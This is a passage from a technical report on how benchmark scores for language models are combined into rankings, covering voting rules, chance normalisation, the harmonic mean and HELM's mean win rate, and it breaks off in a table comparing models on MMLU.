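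On GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places, from 15th to second, under the plurality and Dowdall rules. Both rules reward first places heavily, and people had the best scores on a few tasks, including RTE and MNLI. Under Borda, which also counts the tasks on which people did badly, the baseline stayed outside the top seven. The gain was fragile because it depended on people holding sole first place on those few tasks, which they lose once a model matches their score. Microsoft reported that its T-NLRv5 model had reached human parity on RTE and MNLI, the last two GLUE tasks on which people had been ahead.

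Some of these rules produce too many ties to order a whole leaderboard well. Plurality gives 0 points to every system that never comes first, so most systems tie. Only one of the seven lowest GLUE systems under plurality was also among the seven lowest under the arithmetic mean. Rofin and colleagues explain that plurality and Minimax are meant to pick a winner and are indecisive as rankings. The low or negative τ for these two rules is therefore weak evidence that the published order was wrong.

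The correlations for Borda also look too low. Rofin and colleagues report that Borda and the arithmetic mean agree on the first six SuperGLUE systems, in the same order, and on which seven come last. The two rankings could then order at most 57 of the 231 pairs among the 22 systems differently, so τ must be at least 0.5, but the reported value is 0.24. Colombo and colleagues also compared Borda with the mean and found a τ of 0.92 for 105 GLUE systems and 0.91 for 24 SuperGLUE systems. At 0.91, the two rankings agree on about 95% of pairs. Their study used a different selection of systems and counted the SuperGLUE diagnostic sets as tasks, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The overlap between the lists is safer evidence, and it shows that switching to Borda changes the published order very little.

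The XTREME ranking changed more, with a τ of 0.82 across 15 systems. The system ranked third by the mean was sixth by Borda. Rankings changed most on nine collections of automatically generated text, such as summaries, translations and dialogue, which Colombo and colleagues scored with metrics on very different scales. They compared the mean with two versions of Borda, one that pools the rankings of all test items and one that first combines them within each metric. The three methods produced three different winners on eight of the nine collections. The correlation between the mean and the two-step version ranged from 0.01 to 0.52. It makes sense that the rule matters more there than on GLUE, where most metrics are accuracies or F1 scores.

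Colombo and colleagues also argue that Borda resists corrupted data better than the mean. They simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some of the tasks. The mean ranked more than 75% of pairs wrongly once two to five tasks were reversed, while the two-step Borda count did so only at ten or eleven. However, the reversed tasks generally had wider gaps between systems than the sound ones, and such gaps distort a mean most. On a leaderboard where every score is between 0 and 100, a single bad task can distort the mean less.

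### Leaving tasks out or weighting them

*The Benchmark Lottery* kept the arithmetic mean and changed the set of tasks instead. Six different models came first on at least one of its four-task subsets of SuperGLUE, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters at least as much as the rule for combining scores. Among a selection of the designs, most of them Transformer variants, the Switch Transformer had the highest mean over all eight tasks. The Universal Transformer came first on WSC alone, and a variant with a different output layer came first on BoolQ and CB together. The average correlation between the ranking on a single task and the overall ranking was 0.65.

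*The Benchmark Lottery* reports that three weak designs never reached the top five in any of the combinations it lists. A suite can therefore filter out poor models reliably even when its ranking of the best ones is close to arbitrary.

Colombo and colleagues repeated this kind of test for both rules. They drew random subsets of the tasks, ranked the systems on each subset and compared the result with the same rule's ranking on all tasks. Borda's rankings changed less than the mean's, most clearly when between a quarter and three quarters of the tasks remained. One likely reason is that Borda caps the points each task can contribute, whereas a task with widely spread scores can dominate a mean. Stability alone does not make a ranking right, since listing the systems alphabetically would also be perfectly stable.

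Changing the task weights can also change the winner. Rofin and colleagues calculated that ten of the 22 SuperGLUE systems could become the Condorcet winner under some set of weights. T5, for example, wins if BoolQ and exact match on MultiRC each get half the weight. The other twelve systems, including RoBERTa, cannot win under any weights. Weights as extreme as those for T5 rarely match what a user needs, but the calculation identifies the systems that are not the best for any purpose.

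Voting still involves weights, because someone has to decide what gets a vote. Rofin and colleagues trained seven models on the GLUE tasks and ranked them by performance, use of computing resources and social bias. DeBERTa had the best average performance. But the plain Borda count included four measures of computing use for each task, and it favoured DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, which are smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa that need less computation. The researchers then gave performance a weight of 0.4 and the other two criteria 0.3 each, ranked the models within each criterion and combined the three rankings. This time ALBERT, another compact relative of BERT, won. In the plain count, a criterion with more measures had more influence on the result, just as a skill with more tasks has more influence on an average.

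The head-to-head rules handle missing scores more easily than an average does. Copeland and Minimax can skip the tasks on which one of two systems has no score, while an average needs a substitute value. VALUE, a suite for models that process video, has human scores for only some of its 11 tasks, and on the available scores the human baseline beat all six models head to head. Rofin and colleagues also deleted random scores from GLUE and SuperGLUE, filling the gaps with median values to compute the mean. The top seven changed less under Copeland than under the mean. On VALUE, where the models were close together, Minimax was the least stable rule.

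### The case for the plain mean

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) criticises the arithmetic mean but still calls it the prevailing approach. Anyone can check a mean with a calculator, and readers can easily see how much each task contributed to it, which is how MultiRC's role in DeBERTa's victory over the human baseline came to light.

A model's mean also does not depend on which other models are on the leaderboard. The human score on SuperGLUE was 89.8 in 2019 and was unchanged in 2022, after dozens of new submissions. The human Borda total would have grown with every new system that people beat on any task. Under each of the five voting rules, a new submission can reverse the order of two older systems. Arrow's theorem, a classic result about elections, implies that no reasonable rule based on rankings alone avoids every such problem.

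Finally, the mean preserves the size of differences, which ranks discard. In the SuperGLUE ranking that Rofin and colleagues used, the first three systems were within 0.4 points of one another, while the fifth and sixth were 2.6 points apart. Someone deciding whether a slightly better model is worth a much higher cost needs to know the size of the gap.

A developer can also exploit this sensitivity to large differences. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how many tasks a developer would have to cheat on, by training a model on their test data, to reach first place. Among 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the developer of the median model would have to cheat on 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean and 22 under mean win rate. A near-perfect score on one task can offset several poor ones in an average, but under a win rate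 it counts no more than a narrow first place. Mean win rate gives the same order as the Borda count when there are no ties. MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into vectors, uses the Borda count for its leaderboard.

On balance, the mean is a sound default for suites like GLUE and SuperGLUE, where most metrics share a scale and the Borda count gives nearly the same order. It should not be the only basis for judging a lead of less than a point, or for comparing systems with very different strengths across tasks, such as people and models. Publishing the order under a second rule takes almost no extra work and shows which places hold under both.

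The systems on these leaderboards were mostly fine-tuned models from 2019 to 2022, and nobody has to choose between them today. The finding about close races still applies, though, and some recent papers check for it. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use software tools on financial tasks, ranked 13 models by the average of nine metrics. It then tried leaving out each metric in turn, giving equal weight to the two families of metrics, and replacing the mean with the median. The same three models stayed on top under every change, and τ never fell below 0.974. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so a τ of 0.974 means that one pair changed places.

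*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports both average ranks and average accuracy and finds that they give similar results. EngGPT2 leads the other Italian models by more than 15 points, too much for the choice of rule to affect its lead.

Averaging and voting also differ less when individual questions act as the voters. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that if each model answers each question once, a question can only divide the models into those that got it right and those that got it wrong, so the Borda order is the same as the order by accuracy. The two orders differ only when each model answers every question several times, because a question can then rank the models by how often they solve it.

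## MMLU, BIG-bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard: allowing for chance and difficulty

Most systems on the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards were trained on each task before being tested on it. The next suites omitted this training and tested what a model had already learned, which made it possible to include far more tasks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects in a single multiple-choice format. BIG-bench collects more than 200 tasks in many formats, each with its own preferred metric. Random guessing has the same expected accuracy on every MMLU subject, but BIG-bench scores have to be put on a common scale before they can be combined.

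### MMLU: 57 subjects in one format

For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Every question has four options, and the prompt includes up to five solved questions on the same subject.

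Crowdworkers scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, a figure based partly on their own guesses where they had no exam statistics. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with the solved examples and 37.7% without them. Its accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, which is about the level of random guessing.

MMLU's overall score is the accuracy over all 14,079 test questions, so subjects with more questions count for more. The smallest subjects have 100 test questions, while Professional Law has 1,534. If a model scores 50% on Professional Law and 80% on every other subject, pooling the questions gives 76.7%, because law makes up 11% of them. Averaging the 57 subject scores gives 79.5%, because each subject then counts equally. Averaging the scores for MMLU's four broad disciplines instead would raise GPT-3's score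 from 43.9% to 44.2%.

Pooling treats the questions as one large exam, so averaging the subject scores better suits a reader who cares about breadth. But the list of subjects is somewhat arbitrary. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), an analysis of how 4,272 models answered MMLU, leaves out the "miscellaneous" subject because its questions have too little in common. A subject average gives that subject the same weight as college chemistry.

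Readers cannot always tell which average a published score uses. ykoreeda (2023), in *MMLU reproducibility issue*, found that a plain average of the subject scores did not reproduce the MMLU figure on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. The maintainers replied that they processed the results further with their own code.

### Three ways to read an answer

In these examples, the choice of average changes a score by a few points at most, but the method for extracting the answer can change it much more. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to three programs that score the same questions differently.

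Suppose the right answer to a question is "B. Carbon dioxide". After the prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "The" as the next word, 0.20 to "B", 0.10 to "C" and less to "A" and "D".

- The original MMLU code compares only the four letters. "B" has the highest probability of the four, so the answer is right.
- The code from HELM, a suite built at Stanford, takes the text that the model would write. The model would write "The", so the answer is wrong.
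- The early-2023 version of the Harness, a testing library from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compares the probabilities of the four complete answers, such as "B. Carbon dioxide". The result depends on the wording and length of each option as well as on the letter.

The prompts also differed slightly; for example, the Harness left out the opening line that names the subject. The table shows accuracy for six of the eight models tested. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

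| Model | Original code | HELM code | Harness code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B ranks third under the original code and first under the Harness. Falcon 7B scores at the level of guessing under the original code but ahead of LLaMA 7B under the Harness. Across all eight models, the gap between the best and the worst is 38 points under the original code and 19 under the Harness. The Harness's developers later rewrote their MMLU code to match the original.

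Developers can also raise a score by prompting differently. Mai and Liang (2024) point out in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that Google used an elaborate prompting method to get a score of 90.04 for Gemini Ultra, and compared it with a GPT-4 score obtained with the usual five examples. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 with five examples.

### BIG-bench: a low and a high score for every task

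BIG-bench stands for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark. Researchers from Google, OpenAI and many other institutions contributed the tasks, and Srivastava and colleagues published the collection in 2022. A single metric would not fit tasks as varied as bracket matching and humour, so each task has a preferred metric, along with a low score that stands for very poor performance and a high score that stands for very good performance. The normalised score for a raw result x is

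normalised score = 100 × (x − low) / (high − low)

and the overall score is the average over the tasks. On a task with a low score of 20 and a high score of 80, a raw 50 becomes 50 and a raw 90 becomes 117, since nothing stops a model from passing the high mark. If the high score were 100 instead, the same raw 50 would become 37.5. Whoever sets the two marks therefore also decides how much a raw point on that task is worth.

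Few researchers ran all of BIG-bench, and a subset called BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) became far more common. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules that reduced BIG-bench to BBH's 23 tasks. They excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or a metric other than multiple choice or exact match. They also excluded every task on which the best model had already beaten the average human rater, which guaranteed, as with SuperGLUE, that people would lead at launch.

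BBH does not use BIG-bench's low and high scores, and its tasks have very different chance levels. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the number of answer options for 16 of them. Seven tasks have two options, so guessing scores 50 on each, while a counting task has 19, so guessing scores about 5. A model that guesses every time would average about 32 over the 16 tasks.

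### Subtracting the chance level

Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 to run the same tests under the same conditions on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The first version averaged raw scores, as a maintainer confirmed to Abulaphia in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?* Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that by 2024 models had reached ordinary human scores on three of the tests, including MMLU, that some models had probably been trained on test data, and that some tests contained errors.

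The second version, which opened in June 2024, has six new benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with up to ten options per question
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions with four options
- MuSR, reasoning about stories of around 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries
- MATH Level 5, the hardest problems from a set of school mathematics competitions
- IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as including a certain keyword
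- BIG-Bench Hard

Hugging Face also changed the formula. If c is the score that guessing would earn, a raw score x becomes

normalised score = 100 × (x − c) / (100 − c)

and anything below chance becomes 0. This is BIG-bench's formula with chance as the low score and 100 as the high score. The table applies it to a raw score of 40.

| Format | Chance level | Raw 40 becomes | Value of one extra raw point |
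|---|---|---|---|
| two options | 50 | 0 | 2 |
| four options | 25 | 20 | 1.33 |
| ten options | 10 | 33.3 | 1.11 |
| free text | 0 | 40 | 1 |

The formula corrects for blind guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest. It gets 20% right by knowledge and a quarter of the remaining 80% by luck, for a total of 40%, which the formula converts back to 20%. But real models seldom guess blindly. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, and then picks at random, gets 50% right and a normalised score of 33.3, although it never knows an answer outright.

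Normalising can change the order of the models because the division makes a raw point on a two-option task count twice as much as one on a free-text task, and because scores are cut off at zero. Subtracting the chance level does not change the order by itself, since every model loses the same number of points. Alina Lozovskaia, one of the maintainers, told InfoQ in *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024) that normalising gives more weight to hard benchmarks, where models score close to chance. This is only loosely true, because the multiplier depends on the number of options, so an easy four-option test gets the same 1.33 as GPQA.

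Hugging Face illustrates the change with two models. Model A scores 0 on a free-text test and 52 on a two-option test, and model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. Normalisation changes A's scores to 0 and 4, which average 2, and B's to 10 and 0, which average 5. B leads only because scores below chance are raised to 0. Otherwise, its 40 would become −20, its average would be −5, and A would still lead. Hugging Face attributes B's 40 to unlucky guessing, which is plausible on a short test. On 250 questions, though, 40 is more than three standard errors below chance, so the cause would probably be something else, such as answers in a format the scorer could not read.

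The cut-off also slightly rewards guessing. A model that guesses on 250 two-option questions scores above 50% about half the time and keeps the gain, while any score below 50% counts as 0. Its expected normalised score is therefore about 2.5.

For benchmarks with subtasks, the order of normalising and averaging also affects the score. In *Raw results to normalized results*, a maintainer told Ilyasch2 that Hugging Face normalises each subtask and then averages. MuSR has three subtasks, with two, five and three options. Raw scores of 45, 40 and 45 become 0, 25 and 17.5, an average of 14.2. Normalising the average raw score by the average chance level would give 13.6 instead.

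MMLU-Pro received a cruder correction. The leaderboard subtracted a flat 10% for chance, but ekurtic noticed, in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine options. Random guessing therefore scores between 10.2% and 14%, which is worth up to 4.4 points after normalisation, or 0.7 points of the six-benchmark average. ekurtic proposed grouping questions by number of options and normalising each group separately. The groups would then need to be weighted by size, because a plain average of all eight would give the ten-option questions only an eighth of the weight, although they make up 83% of the test. A maintainer agreed that the normalisation should change, but the discussion was later closed for inactivity.

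### How the ranking changed

When the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard launched, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with 43.02, ahead of Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67. Hugging Face counted five models from the old top ten whose positions were fairly stable. It had replaced the tests, the formula and parts of the scoring code at the same time, so comparing the old and new rankings does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

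Normalising scores changes which benchmarks look hardest. MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro looked hardest by raw averages, but after normalisation GPQA replaced MMLU-Pro, because most models barely beat guessing on GPQA. Normalisation also widens the gaps between models. On GPQA, Llama-3-70B without instruction training scored 19.67 and the Instruct version scored 4.92, a drop that Hugging Face describes as 15 points. In raw accuracy, the scores are about 39.8% and 28.7%, a drop of 11 points.

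In February 2025, a change in answer extraction shifted the ranking again. On the MATH problems, models had to finish with a fixed sentence containing the answer, and a program compared that answer with the key. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists correct answers that the program had rejected, including a 5 inside a box and 0.333333 for 1/3. A better program credited the 3,751 models with an average of 61 more correct answers on the 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 points. Since MATH is one of six benchmarks, that adds only about 0.8 points to the average overall score. But DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled their MATH scores. The top four models overall kept their places, while many others rose by 200 places or more, which shows how close together the scores in the middle of the ranking were.

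The leaderboard closed soon afterwards. In a post on Hugging Face's site on 14 March 2025, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead". He gave no reason, but praised the many leaderboards that other groups were running and preferred sharing the work to relying on a single company. The page of Hugging Face's evaluation team, *OpenEvals*, lists the project as archived, with more than 11,000 models tested since 2023. Outdated tests may have played a part, since by then the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard.

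### Dividing by a reference system

Hugging Face measured every score against random guessing. Engineers who test computers often divide each result by a reference machine's result on the same program. Fleming and Wallace's 1986 paper *How not to lie with statistics* showed that averaging such ratios with the arithmetic mean leads to wrong conclusions. Suppose system X scores 20 and 80 on two tasks and system Y scores 40 and 50. With X as the reference, Y's ratios average 1.31, but with Y as the reference, X's ratios average 1.05, so each system looks better than the other when the other is the reference.

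| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, raw | 20 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Y, raw | 40 | 50 | 45 | 44.7 |
| Y divided by X | 2 | 0.625 | 1.31 | 1.12 |
| X divided by Y | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.05 | 0.89 |

With X as the reference, X scores 1 by definition and Y scores 1.31, so Y wins. With Y as the reference, Y scores 1 and X scores 1.05, so X wins. The ranking changes because the choice of reference changes how much each task counts. Dividing by X's scores, which are 20 on task 1 and 80 on task 2, makes a point on task 1 count four times as much as a point on task 2. Dividing by Y's scores makes it count only 1.25 times as much.

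Y's geometric mean is 1.12 times X's, whichever system is the reference. Multiplying all the scores on a task by a constant multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same amount, so the order cannot change. That order can still be wrong. If the numbers were running times in seconds, X would rank as the faster machine, with a geometric mean of 40 against Y's 44.7, although X needs 100 seconds to run both programs and Y needs 90.

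Subtracting a chance level can also change which model has the higher geometric mean. Suppose task 1 calls for free text and task 2 is multiple choice with four options. After chance correction, the scores on task 2 become 73.3 for X and 33.3 for Y. X's geometric mean is now 38.3 and Y's is 36.5, so X now wins. With arithmetic means, subtracting a constant from a task's scores never changes the order, but stretching the task's scale can. Chance correction does both, so it can change the order under either mean.

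### The harmonic mean in BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, replaced each of BBH's 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. They revised every task until two reference models, both from Google's Gemini family, scored below 70%. This sometimes meant blocking a shortcut. For example, one model could solve longer true-or-false expressions by evaluating them as Python code, so they replaced some of the values with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that tuning tasks against particular models biases the suite towards those models' failures.

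The new suite deals with guessing mainly through its tasks. Eight of the BBH tasks had two possible answers. Random answers get 8.4% of the new suite's questions right, so there is much less to subtract for chance.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard uses the harmonic mean of its task scores as the overall score, to reward models that do well on all tasks. It argues that an ordinary average can look too favourable when a model does very well on some tasks and fails on others. Since a harmonic mean is undefined when a score is zero, it first adds 1 to every task score.

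DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, has a higher ordinary average than any of the general-purpose models, but two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, have higher harmonic means. R1 scored 0 on two of the 23 tasks, one about tracking the properties of objects and one about finding meeting times. With 1 added to each score, those two tasks account for 59% of the sum of reciprocals that determines R1's harmonic mean.

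The result depends heavily on the added constant. The table recomputes the scores with other values.

| Rule | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-average | 35.2 | 24.4 |
| Harmonic mean, adding 10 | 27.2 | 25.4 |
| Harmonic mean, adding 1 (official) | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| Harmonic mean, adding 0.1 | 1.1 | 6.2 |

Five more right answers among the suite's 4,520 questions, three on one of the tasks where R1 scored 0 and two on the other, would have raised its score to 10.2, above Gemini 2.0 Flash. The zeros may not reflect reasoning ability alone. Kazemi and colleagues found that scores below the level of guessing mostly came from models that ran out of room for their answer and began to produce gibberish, leaving no final answer to extract.

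The harmonic mean exposes a model that cannot be relied on for some kinds of problem, and a user who needs all 23 skills would want to know about R1's two zeros. It is much less useful for ranking models that are all close to zero on something. This did not matter at the top of the ranking, where the gap was large. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model tested, scored 16 or more on every task and had a harmonic mean of 44.8. Kazemi and colleagues went back to pooling all the questions for a small version of the suite with 20 questions per task, where a weak model could easily score 0 by bad luck.

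## HELM: ranking models by how often they win

Subtracting a chance level helps when every task reports some kind of accuracy, but it cannot put accuracy on the same scale as the share of toxic answers or the seconds a model takes to reply. HELM, short for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, measures all of these. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released it in November 2022 and at first declined to combine the results into one score.

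### Sixteen scenarios and seven kinds of metric

The basic unit of HELM is the scenario, a combination of a task, a domain and a language, such as summarising news articles in English. A scenario does the job that a task does in other suites, though some scenarios group several datasets. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, first listed what they would ideally test and then chose 16 core scenarios from the list, so that readers could see what was missing. In each scenario they measured up to seven things:

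- accuracy: how often the answers are right, by whatever metric suits the scenario
- calibration: how well the model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness: accuracy in the worst case when the input contains small changes such as typos
- fairness: accuracy in the worst case when, for example, the input switches to another dialect
- bias: for example, how unevenly the model's text represents men and women
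- toxicity: how often the model's text is offensive
- efficiency: for example, how long the model takes to answer

HELM has 16 scenarios and seven kinds of metric, which make 112 possible pairs, and Liang and colleagues measured 98 of them. Some pairs don't make sense, such as toxicity in a scenario where the model doesn't write its own text.

HELM also tested every model in the same way, using the same prompts with five solved examples. Before HELM, developers had published results on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, and the papers on Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common. HELM raised the coverage to 96% for 30 models from 12 organisations. The evaluation cost about $38,000 in fees to commercial providers and used 19,500 GPU hours.

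HELM's results for each model form a matrix with a row for each scenario and a column for each kind of metric. Liang and colleagues kept the results in that form because, with so many cells, one model almost never beats another in all of them, and they did not believe that any way of combining the cells could suit everybody. Calling one model better means deciding how much each cell matters, and an organisation that wants to run a model on phones will care more about efficiency than a research lab will.

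In HELM's results, T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters, was the most toxic of the 30 models but among the three with the least gender bias, and OpenAI's davinci showed the opposite pattern. TNLG v2, a large model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy on a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the inputs were changed slightly. A single average would have hidden these differences. But Liang and colleagues admitted that a matrix of scores can overwhelm readers, and compared single numbers to GDP and calorie counts, which are crude but useful. They left the choice of a single number to future work.

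"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" reduced each column of results to one number per model, the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model wins. The paper reported this share separately for every kind of metric except efficiency, which it described as meaningless on its own. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on accuracy, winning more than 90% of its comparisons. The public leaderboard soon ranked models by this share, under the name mean win rate.

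### Mean win rate, step by step

In each scenario, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats. Its mean win rate is the average of these win rates over all scenarios. The table shows three invented models, with the win rate in brackets after each score.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.1 (1) | 45.1 (1) | 50 (0.5) | 55.1 | 0.83 |
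| B | 70.0 (0.5) | 45.0 (0.5) | 80 (1) | 65.0 | 0.67 |
| C | 60.0 (0) | 30.0 (0) | 40 (0) | 43.3 | 0 |

In scenario 1, A beats both B and C, so its win rate is 1. B beats only C, so its win rate is 0.5. A's mean win rate is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83, and B's is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. A therefore ranks first, although it leads B by only 0.1 points in two scenarios and trails by 30 in the third.

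Small changes can therefore matter more than large ones. If A raised its score in scenario 3 from 50 to 79.9, its mean win rate would not change. If B gained just 0.2 points in scenario 1, the two models would swap places. *InstructEval* (2023), a comparison of ways to choose prompts, rejected the win rate because it shows the order of the models but not how far apart they are. Rescaling each score between a poor and an excellent mark, as BIG-bench does, keeps the distances. But *InstructEval* found such marks hard to obtain for its many tests, because experts have to set them.

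The win rate also measures a model only against the other models in the comparison. If there are no ties, the mean win rates of all the models average exactly 0.5. If every model improved by 20 points in every scenario, no win rate would change, so win rates cannot show progress over time.

However, the win rate works with any mixture of metrics. A scenario that scores translations by BLEU, where good systems may stay far below 100, has the same influence as one that scores exact match. Calculating the win rate doesn't require a chance level or high and low reference scores.

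### How a weak model can change the winner

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, tested how much HELM's ranking depended on choices that its builders could reasonably have made differently. They used the scores of 37 models on the 16 core scenarios, which contain 40 datasets and about 65,000 test examples. To imitate a HELM with other scenarios, they randomly resampled the existing ones 1,000 times, with replacement, and recalculated the mean win rates each time. They repeated the procedure for the datasets and for the examples.

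The ranking stayed nearly the same with only a tenth of the examples. The choice of scenarios mattered much more, and Perlitz and colleagues concluded that a different but equally valid set would quite likely have produced a different winner. Even with all the examples, models in neighbouring places often swapped, and the benchmark could at best sort models into groups of about two. In one comparison, the top two models swapped places 22% of the time, or 14% when each of the 40 datasets counted as a separate scenario.

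How the builders group datasets can also decide which model wins. Suppose one model scores 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four datasets and another scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, so each wins on two. If the builders merge the first two datasets into one scenario, the first model wins one scenario and the second wins two.

These redraws do not show that an average would be steadier. Colombo and colleagues found that removing tasks changed Borda rankings less than rankings by the mean, and the win rate is a form of Borda count. With only 16 scenarios, any rule will probably have trouble separating two close models.

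The stronger objection applies to the win rate but not to the mean. Perlitz and colleagues found that the top two models on HELM, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's largest model, swapped places depending on whether the table included Cohere Medium, a smaller model too weak to compete for first place. They explain why this happens with models like D, E and F below. Model G is this report's addition and extends the example by one step.

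| Model | Scores in three scenarios | Only D and E | With F | With F and G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| E | 12, 12, 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F | 9, 9, 9 | | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| G | 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 | | | 0.44 |

At first E leads, winning two of the three scenarios. When F joins, D beats it in all three scenarios, but E beats it in only two, because F scores 9 in the third scenario and E scores 8. D and E are now tied. When G joins, D moves ahead, although D's and E's answers have not changed. Each further model of this kind pushes D's mean win rate closer to 1 and leaves E's at 0.67.

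This situation is common because developers often release the same model in several sizes. The smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest but do slightly worse at everything, which helps the largest. A developer could also create this situation on purpose by entering many near-copies of a model, each with one extra mistake per scenario. The conference version, *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2024), calls the mean win rate "unreliable and gameable".

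Another loophole is that HELM left a scenario out of a model's average if the model had no score for it. Perlitz and colleagues give the example of a model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Its mean is 0.6, but it would be 0.9 if the model had no score in the third scenario. Testing every model in every scenario closes this loophole, but not the one involving near-copies. HELM came close to full coverage, at 96%.

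### The return to the average

About a year after the original release, CRFM introduced a smaller suite. Liang, Mai and colleagues explain in *HELM Lite* that they dropped the robustness and fairness tests because the results had closely followed accuracy, and calibration because outsiders could no longer see the probabilities of many newer models. The smaller suite mainly tested capability, with one default accuracy metric per scenario instead of the original matrix's seven columns.

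HELM Lite considered a plain average of the scenario scores, which is easy to understand and can be interpreted without reference to other models. But its scenarios use different metrics, such as exact match, F1 and BLEU, and it found averaging them "dubious semantically". It therefore kept the mean win rate, noting that this depends on which models are in the table. *VHELM* (2024), a suite for 22 models that process both images and text, also reported mean win rates.

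In 2025 CRFM switched to ranking models by mean score in a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. Gordienko and colleagues give two reasons for the change in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*. The win rate depends on which models are in the comparison, as with the near-copies, and it is sensitive to small changes in scenario scores, as with the 0.1-point lead. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores. Its best model with downloadable weights, Qwen3 235B, has a mean score of 0.786, which won't change when other models are added. The old objection to averaging still holds wherever scenarios use metrics with different scales.

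The HELM software went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to the project's documentation page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Software projects usually do this when they stop adding features.

### Arrow's theorem

The trouble with near-copies is not a mistake in the win-rate formula that a cleverer formula could repair. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that also covers benchmarks. The candidates are the models. The voters can be scenarios, tasks or metrics, as long as each one ranks the models. If there are at least three models and at least two voters, no rule for combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

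- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Its result is a consistent order. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the result.
- No single voter always decides the result alone.
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how the voters rank A against B, and not on where they place C.

The mean win rate breaks the last condition, as the example of D and E shows. Ranking the models by accuracy alone breaks the fourth. A third option is majority rule, which compares two models at a time and puts the one that more voters favour ahead. It meets the last condition, because the comparison of two models doesn't depend on a third, but it can break the second by ranking models in a cycle.

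The theorem does not apply to an average of scores, because an average uses more than the order of the models. But averaging requires a common scale, and HELM's original mix of accuracy, toxicity and speed does not have one.

### Cycles and swaps on HELM's MMLU data

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues looked for both failures in HELM's results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. HELM recorded several metrics for each subject, including how long the model took and how long its answer was. Here the metrics are the voters, and each subject is a separate election. The table shows three models' results on formal logic. Higher is better for accuracy, and lower is better for the other two metrics.

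| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
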